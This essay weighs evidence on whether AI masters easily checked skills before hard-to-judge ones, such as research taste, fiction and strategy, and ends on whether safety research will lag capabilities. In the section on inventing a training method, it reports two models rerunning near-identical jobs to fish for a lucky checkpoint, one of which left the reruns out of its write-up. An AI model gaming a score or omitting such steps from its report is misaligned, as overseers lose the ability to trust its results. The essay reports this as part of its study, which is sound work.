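None of this shows whether unverified skills are falling further behind as frontier models improve. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 essay about AI systems doing a growing share of AI development, argues that they are not. It says every capability the company can measure, including "squishier" ones, "has so far followed the same curve". Its two examples are code quality and success on open-ended tasks.

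The essay reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of the most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude judge decided which sessions succeeded, and the mix of tasks changed over time. "Open-ended" meant that the task had no clear specification, but such a task can still have a clear result. In the essay's example, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the fault to one obscure setting. Anyone could verify the fix by checking whether the crashes stopped.

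For code quality, the essay relies on the opinion of Anthropic's staff, many of whom thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. That would be a large change from METR's results, but the maintainers in METR's study judged code from older models on other projects and did not know which changes were AI-written.

The measurement closest to taste tests how well models choose the next step in research. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do. Another Claude judged the suggestions, knowing how each session had ended. It preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best of April 2026. The rise is about twice its standard error if the two results are treated as independent.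 At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This looks like real improvement from a level well below a good researcher's, and according to the essay, large gaps remain in choosing goals.

Robert Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) summarizes an interview recorded in July 2026 in which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord draws a different conclusion. Like Karpathy, Ord stresses practice on tasks that can be checked automatically, and he thinks this explains why the recent leaps are concentrated in maths and coding. In his example, an AI learning to run a café profitably would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. He thinks there is little theory of how an AI would reach a superhuman level at such skills.

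This implies a lower curve for unverified skills, but the summary describes a mechanism without measuring the curve. Ord also gives a reason to distrust some measurements. He suspects that models have become better at avoiding mistakes people can detect, so their answers may be getting vaguer and harder to refute instead of more accurate. An LLM judge could score those vaguer answers as better.

Anthropic and Ord could both be right if unverified skills improve at the same rate from a lower starting point. Suppose a model has even odds of succeeding at a verified task and odds of 1 to 8 at an unverified one. If the verified odds double every four months, the unverified odds could double equally fast or, say, every eight months:

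| Month | Verified | Unverified, same rate | Unverified, half the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 11% | 11% |
| 12 | 89% | 50% | 26% |
| 24 | 98% | 89% | 50% |

If both skills improve at the same rate, the unverified skill always scores what the verified one scored 12 months earlier. If the unverified skill improves at half the rate, the delay grows from 12 months to 18 and then 24. Researchers should compare these delays rather than the gap in percentage points, because even with a constant delay the gap shrinks from 39 points to about 10 as the verified score approaches 100%.

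Anthropic's figures don't allow that comparison because the essay measures some skills in hours of human work, others as multiples of speed and others as shares of sessions. METR's data come closer because they include test scores and maintainers' reviews of the same code. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. The difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that were the best available when released. Five models from 2024 and 2025 are too few to show whether the delay is growing.

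Researchers could get better data by giving a fixed set of tasks to every major model over several years, with the same instructions and chance to revise. A program would score what it can, and experts would judge the rest without knowing who wrote it, with human work mixed in as a baseline. The experts would need time to check claims and try out advice, so that vague answers don't pass as good ones. The tasks should include some that automated tests can barely measure the quality of, such as letters and business plans, because as models get better at writing code that works, the readability of their code may improve more than their prose does.

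Even a constant delay would not prove that verified skills transfer, because fuzzier skills might keep up through direct training with reward models, which DeepSeek used for R1. A developer could separate the two explanations by training two copies of one frontier model with equal computation, one using only verifiers and the other using verifiers and reward models, though this would be expensive. If the experts judged the verifier-only copy's letters and plans to be as good as the other copy's, developers could rely mainly on verifiers. If they judged them worse, progress in these skills would depend on how good the learned rewards are.

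## Predict which human abilities AI acquires first

If verified training transfers mainly to similar tasks, AI systems should acquire human abilities roughly in the order in which developers can check the results. Karpathy, who makes the same prediction, argues that the best predictor of whether computers would take over a job in the 1980s was whether somebody could write down the exact steps, as with typing or bookkeeping, and that for AI it is whether somebody can check the result. He expects rapid progress in maths, code and puzzles, possibly beyond the best experts, and slower progress in creative and strategic work and in tasks that need context and common sense. Wei likewise predicts a "jagged edge" of abilities from his verifier's law.

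The prediction would be wrong if AI did badly at something easy to check, or well at something hard to check. But once AI has acquired a skill, someone can usually point to a way of checking it and claim it was easy to check all along. A fair test therefore depends on whether a developer could have scored many attempts with little effort before AI succeeded.

### Proofs, programs and games

In November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. The proof was written in 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*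 (2026).

Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that three days after Alpöge's release, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, also with Lean versions. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP and had been open since the late 1970s. It says that no method using only polynomially many additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a number derived from a square table of numbers.

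Formal proof is about as easy to check as any task, so both results fit the prediction. But no developer could have trained a model on either theorem by rewarding complete proofs, because every early attempt would have scored zero. The ability must have come from pretraining and practice on other problems, perhaps helped by splitting the proof into smaller steps that a checker could confirm one at a time. People had chosen both questions decades earlier, so the models did not have to decide what was worth proving.

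In coding, progress has been fastest where a program can measure the result. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the same code, which trains a small AI model, without breaking the code. Every attempt can be scored by timing the code, and even a small improvement raises the score. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

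Games are a similar case, with much less money at stake. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty within six months. The game takes planning, but each run ends in a win or a loss, and anyone can restart it.

### Fiction and judgment at work

The evidence that AI lags in fiction is older. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' 2025 comparison, expert readers strongly preferred human passages to the AI's, but they preferred the AI's after it had trained on an author's complete works. This counts against a strict version of the prediction, because the AI improved by imitation, without a verifier.

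Newer models have replaced the ones in that study, so it can't show how far fiction lags in late 2026. Finding out would take new blind comparisons by trained readers.

More recent evidence about taste comes from a different kind of work. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick asked Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941 into an engaging website. The first version was accurate but joyless, a fifteen-week course with tests. The second was a children's game with bells to ring. Each time, the model missed the problem but fixed it within minutes once told about it.

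This suggests that the model could produce better work than it submitted. Motwani and colleagues found the opposite with small models writing fiction, which could pick out stories that were better than the ones they usually wrote. Mollick's account is one person's experience of one model, and he wonders whether his instructions were partly to blame.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a more systematic test at the research group Epoch AI. The group gave six models 11 tasks from its own work and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that required judgment or inferring a pattern from examples. For example, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style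 but produced a cluttered chart, while a staff designer made a simple one.

Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these results, so an average of 65% doesn't mean that AI can do 65% of the work. Epoch had already dropped one basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably on the first try. A month later, Hong (2026) tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and again none met the employee standard.

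### Choosing experiments

Research taste seems to be a clear example of a hard-to-check skill, yet AI has surpassed experts at one part of it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose and interpret experiments on eight open-ended AI research problems. The model being tested described each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, the same in every run, ran it on a single GPU. The budget was 40 GPU-hours. Twenty-four experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and the best expert attempt at each problem was the standard for comparison.

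The main measure is a ratio of computing time:

compute multiplier = GPU-hours the expert needs to reach a score ÷ GPU-hours the model needs to reach it

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, which means it would take about 17 hours to reach a score that took an expert 40. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably faster, but how much faster is uncertain. Its runs cost $282 on average, while an expert's cost $9,123, including salary.

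These problems were much easier to check than most research. Jaffe and Sherburn describe them as "deliberately easy to verify" and say that scoring usually takes under ten minutes and has little noise. After each experiment, the model saw a validation score that predicted its final result well. TasteVal therefore measures taste in choosing the next step towards a goal that a program can score.

The researchers also removed that score from four problems, so the model had no validation data and did not know how its final score would be computed. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts never tried the altered versions, so we don't know whether their performance would have dropped less. The results do suggest that much of the measured skill depends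 on frequent, accurate feedback.

The models also handled uncertain results worse than the experts did. The best experts first measured how much scores varied between repeated runs and then ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

Jaffe and Sherburn sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by how original they were and found none with a component new to the literature. The experts' submissions had none either, which weakens this as evidence of a human advantage. About 72% of the experts' submissions combined known methods, 20% tuned an existing recipe and 8% changed a known component. Forty GPU-hours may be too little compute for anyone to invent a new component.

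### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked them to invent a new way to train language models. Epoch AI compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) had published after the models' training data ended. SDPO uses written feedback, such as an error message that explains why a program failed, whereas ordinary RLVR uses only a score.

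GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it also slowed training, and correcting for that lowered the figure to 15%. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol did not mention the reruns in its write-up.

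This result supports the prediction less than it first seems to. Although inventing a method sounds like a matter of taste, a program scored the outcome here too. Checking one attempt is easy enough, but practising takes a lot of compute. R1-Zero trained on more than five million attempts. At 3,000 GPU-hours each, that many attempts would take over 15 billion GPU-hours, or about 1.7 million years on one GPU.

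The two tests also set different standards:

| | TasteVal | Epoch's test |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Get the best score on a given problem | Invent a training method |
| Computing budget per run | 40 GPU-hours | 3,000 GPU-hours |
| Human standard | Best of a few experts with the same budget | A published method that worked |
| Best result | Opus 5.5, 2.3 times as efficient | GPT-5.6 Sol, 15% of the gain |

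Epoch chose SDPO because it had succeeded, and many human researchers with 3,000 GPU-hours would also fail to match it. The models in Epoch's test were older than Opus 5.5. Two newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, did not fully match it either, so models had trouble carrying out an idea as well as coming up with one.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports on two cases that no program could score. Agents had six days to work on the central question of an unpublished paper, and that paper's authors judged the result. They rejected both results, although the agents did all the engineering without help. Two cases are a small sample, but they are consistent with Epoch's finding that models handle defined tasks better than open-ended ones.

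### Choosing questions

TasteVal did not measure how well models choose a research question, which comes before choosing an experiment. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models' proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. The importance of a question is much harder to settle than the quality of a study design, which can be checked for recognized faults such as comparing groups that differed from the start.

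*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the research communities in broad directions but fell far behind in concrete approaches. This need not contradict Hall and Myers, because *IdeaTaste* measures resemblance to what researchers did, so a sound approach that nobody happened to try would score poorly.

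### Diagnosing difficult cases

Diagnosis often has a right answer, even though medicine also seems to depend on judgment. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) compared the company's MAI-DxO system with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which both asked questions and ordered tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

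When a case has a known diagnosis, the system's answer can be checked against it, and a simulated patient can repeat the same consultation any number of times. By both standards, the skill was verifiable before the system acquired it. The hardest cases also make the system look somewhat better than it is, because a generalist would normally refer those patients to a specialist. This explanation is weaker for the emergency cases, where the system led by 33 points.

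The result is weak evidence about the parts of medicine that lack an answer key. A doctor can make a correct diagnosis without knowing whether a frail patient would prefer to avoid surgery, or whether someone will take the prescribed tablets. In a real clinic, the doctor may also never learn the true diagnosis of a patient who recovers and doesn't return.

### Simple questions about pictures

Visual perception is the clearest exception in the other direction. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tests models on questions that are easy for people, and visual errors caused 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped considerably with text and symbols but very little with vision. Questions that people found easier tended to be harder for models, with a rank correlation of −0.64.

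Most such questions are easy to check. *HumanSightBench* (2026) contains 2,876 visual questions with short answers, and models were consistently weak on them. A developer could make many more with graphics software, because the scene data provides the correct answers, such as how many cubes a scene contains and which one is in front.

Some of the 73% may reflect how the exam was made, because it used only questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly. Such a sample shows where models still fail, but not how often they fail in ordinary use. The best models also solved at least 99.3% of the groups of related questions on at least one try, although none was consistently right on more than 92.4%. Reinforcement learning needs occasional successes, so it would have plenty to learn from here.

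Some perception errors are also easier to reduce with more work than others. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), running models in an agent loop cut misidentified objects, people and roles from 181 to 147 across 387 tasks. But mistakes in which a model assumed that things overlapping in the picture were aligned in space only fell from 102 to 101. If a model's internal representation of a scene leaves out depth, reasoning about that representation for longer can't recover it.

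### Separate verifiability from its rivals

Four other factors could lead AI to acquire abilities in much the same order: how much training data exists, how much customers will pay, how long the task takes, and how easily a model can repeat it. The table compares six abilities using rough judgments.

| Ability | Easy to check | Cheap to repeat | Much training data | High demand | Quick for people | AI in late 2026 |
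|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving famous conjectures | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Beyond experts |
| Speeding up code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Beyond experts |
| Playing *Slay the Spire* | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | Wins over 90% of runs |
| Simple questions about pictures | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Behind most people |
| Writing fiction | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Uncertain |
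| Choosing research questions | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Behind leading experts |

A shortage of training data can't explain why fiction would lag, because models are trained on an enormous amount of it. It is a better explanation for vision, where Patel has argued that good material is much scarcer than text. It is likely that data determines what a model can do at the start of reinforcement learning, and that how well its output can be checked determines how far training can improve it from there.

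Commercial demand affects which checkable skill a company trains first. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that Astra scored 170 in maths on Epoch's index and 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Work in both fields is easy to check, so verifiability can't explain why the two companies have different strengths, but different priorities could.

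Demand also influences what people check and measure. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) chose 11 fields for its benchmark based on where the best models would have the most impact, and left out government and real estate. Companies also pay experts to write tests and rubrics in profitable fields, which makes work in those fields easier to verify. But demand can't be the whole explanation, because few customers pay for AI to play *Slay the Spire* or work on the Riemann hypothesis.

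*Length* matters because a long task offers more chances to go wrong. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, lists METR's estimates of the length of task that models complete half the time, which rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026. But if length were the main obstacle, AI should have mastered the condolence letter, which a person can write in half an hour, long before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which filled 17 million lines.

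*Repeated attempts* are the hardest factor to separate from verifiability, because reinforcement learning needs both. Epoch's test comes closest to separating them, since its result was easy to score but each attempt was very expensive. Computer use also helps separate them, because the outcome is often easy to check but live websites are hard to practise on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Better practice copies of software could explain the improvement, but so could better vision or a generally more capable model.

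The record therefore supports a narrower prediction than Karpathy's. AI tends to acquire an ability early if a developer can easily score and repeat attempts, provided the model already succeeds sometimes. Vision shows that these conditions are not always enough. A stronger test would be to have people rate several hundred tasks on all five factors now, then check which ratings predict improvement over the next two years.

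### Forecast an occupation task by task

An occupation mixes tasks of very different verifiability, so a forecast should start with the tasks. Epoch AI did this for its own field in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, which takes its name from a US database of occupations. It divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. A similar procedure works for other jobs:

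1. List the job's main tasks and estimate the share of working hours each takes.
2. For each task, name the cheapest check that an experienced colleague would accept, and say how long it takes.
3. Ask whether a model could practise the task thousands of times without affecting real people.
4. Give a current model a few real examples, and have colleagues who don't know who did the work decide whether they would accept it.
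5. Rank the tasks, write down the expected order and date, and compare it with what happens.

The fourth step guards against errors in the earlier ones. For example, a forecast based only on ease of checking would have overrated AI's vision. The colleagues should also give a yes or no on whether the result is usable, because a result that meets 65% of the criteria may still not be.

Here is the procedure applied to a graphic designer at a research organization and to a general practitioner. The hours are invented.

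| Occupation and task | Hours | Check | Expected order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer: turn data into a standard chart | 25% | Compare the plotted values with the data | Already possible |
| Designer: find overlapping or unreadable text | 10% | A program or a quick look | Soon |
| Designer: lay out a new graphic in the house style | 40% | Other designers' preferences | Later |
| Designer: settle with a colleague what to show | 25% | Whether readers understand the point | Last |
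| Doctor: suggest a diagnosis from history and tests | 25% | Confirmed diagnosis | Already strong in simulated cases |
| Doctor: write notes and referral letters | 25% | Comparison with a recording | Soon |
| Doctor: agree on a treatment the patient will follow | 30% | The patient's health months later | Late |
| Doctor: examine the patient | 20% | Examination by a second doctor | Depends on robots |

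The slow tasks limit the effect on the whole job. If AI makes a share *s* of the hours ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the job as a whole speeds up by

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *s* + *s*/10)

The first two tasks make up 35% of the designer's hours, so speeding them up makes the job only 1.46 times as fast. Adding layouts raises the share to 75% and makes the job 3.1 times as fast. Diagnosis and paperwork make up half of the doctor's hours, so speeding them up makes the job 1.8 times as fast. The number of doctors could still stay the same if shorter waiting times brought in more patients.

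This forecast is least certain about the designer's layouts. Designers' preferences are learnable, and a house style comes with a large archive of approved graphics. A developer could train a reward model on that archive, much as Li and colleagues did with published papers. The main reason to place layouts later is that Fable 5.1 failed at one, and a newer model might succeed.

### Philosophy and strategy

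Some work has neither an accepted check nor an easy way to try again. In philosophy, a proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but philosophers mostly disagree about the premises. Suppose someone argues that we must save a drowning child if we can do so with little sacrifice, that distance makes no moral difference, and that we must therefore give to help distant children in danger. Once the argument is stated formally, a program can confirm that it is valid, but can't determine whether distance makes a moral difference.

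A developer could train a reward model on philosophers' judgments instead, but philosophers disagree about central questions, so the reward model would mostly learn which views were common among its raters. It may be better to reward narrower skills that people can check fairly well, such as finding a contradiction or stating an opponent's view in a way the opponent accepts. A model with those skills would be a good critic, though it might defend a false view as skilfully as a true one.

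Strategy produces too few results to train on, because nobody can replay a war the way a model can replay *Slay the Spire*. Forecasting is a partial substitute, because a model trained only on texts from before a given date can practise predicting what happened next. But a strategist needs to know what a different choice would have led to, and the record shows only what followed the choice somebody made.

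Mollick ran into a small version of this problem when he asked Fable 5.2 to launch a business. It screened 22 ideas and proposed a service that tells equipment sellers about planned public projects. The plan would have impressed him if it had come from a team of his MBA students. The model estimated a 20% to 40% chance of success, but Mollick stopped before finding out whether the business would succeed.

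### Will safety research fall behind?

The same gap could make AI development more dangerous. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, considers whether AI systems could do much of the work of making later systems safe. He distinguishes research that tries to raise a measurable number, ordinary experimental science, and conceptual research, which relies on arguments that experiments can't readily settle. People will probably find AI's conceptual work the hardest to evaluate. If capabilities research consists mostly of raising numbers, while safety research depends more on conceptual work, AI could speed up capabilities research first.

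AI already seems to be speeding up progress in AI capabilities. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's November 2026 examination of AI development at Anthropic. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. If safety research kept its old pace, capabilities would gain two years' worth of progress for every year of progress in safety.

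One reply is that much safety research is measurable too. Anthropic had a team of Claude agents work on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The measure was

share recovered = (score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the weak supervisor's own score, and the ceiling is the strong model's score when it trains on correct answers. If the floor is 60 and the ceiling is 80, a score of 70 recovers half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

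The result was striking, but people had chosen the safety problem and written the scoring rule. The method also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The experiment shows that AI can accelerate safety research once somebody has found a good measure, but finding that measure may be the conceptual part of the research.

A second reply is that developers can train judgment directly. Anthropic describes TASTE, a benchmark that tests whether a model can pick which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, while another human researcher would agree on an estimated 77%. With so few pairs, the standard error of the model's score is about 5 points, so the model is probably, though not certainly, better than guessing.

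The benchmark was difficult to build because researchers' scores at first agreed with those of colleagues outside the group only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Letting the raters discuss their scores and keeping only the confident ones raised agreement to 68%. Discussion may have exposed mistakes, but discarding uncertain cases also makes the test easier, and the hardest proposals to judge may be the most important.

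A third reply is that capabilities research also needs taste. One of the creators of *TASTE* makes this point and adds that training on one hard-to-check benchmark probably transfers poorly to others, because otherwise models would be much stronger in general by now. If capabilities research is also held back until AI learns judgment, safety research is less likely to fall behind.

But capabilities research may need less judgment. Anthropic argues that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that AI would therefore keep speeding up development even if it never acquired good research taste. METR's finding of no bottlenecks so far is consistent with this. Safety researchers can often work the same way, except when a failure would be too subtle to notice or too serious to allow even once.

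Carlsmith hopes that progress on the measurable parts will help with the rest. Researchers can use AI to run experiments on how people and models evaluate difficult arguments, for example by planting a flaw in an argument and measuring how often reviewers find it. This lets researchers check evaluations of conceptual work against a known answer, but only for flaws that somebody knew how to plant. If these methods arrive after AI has automated capabilities research, safety researchers will have to judge the conceptual work of much more capable systems before they know how to.
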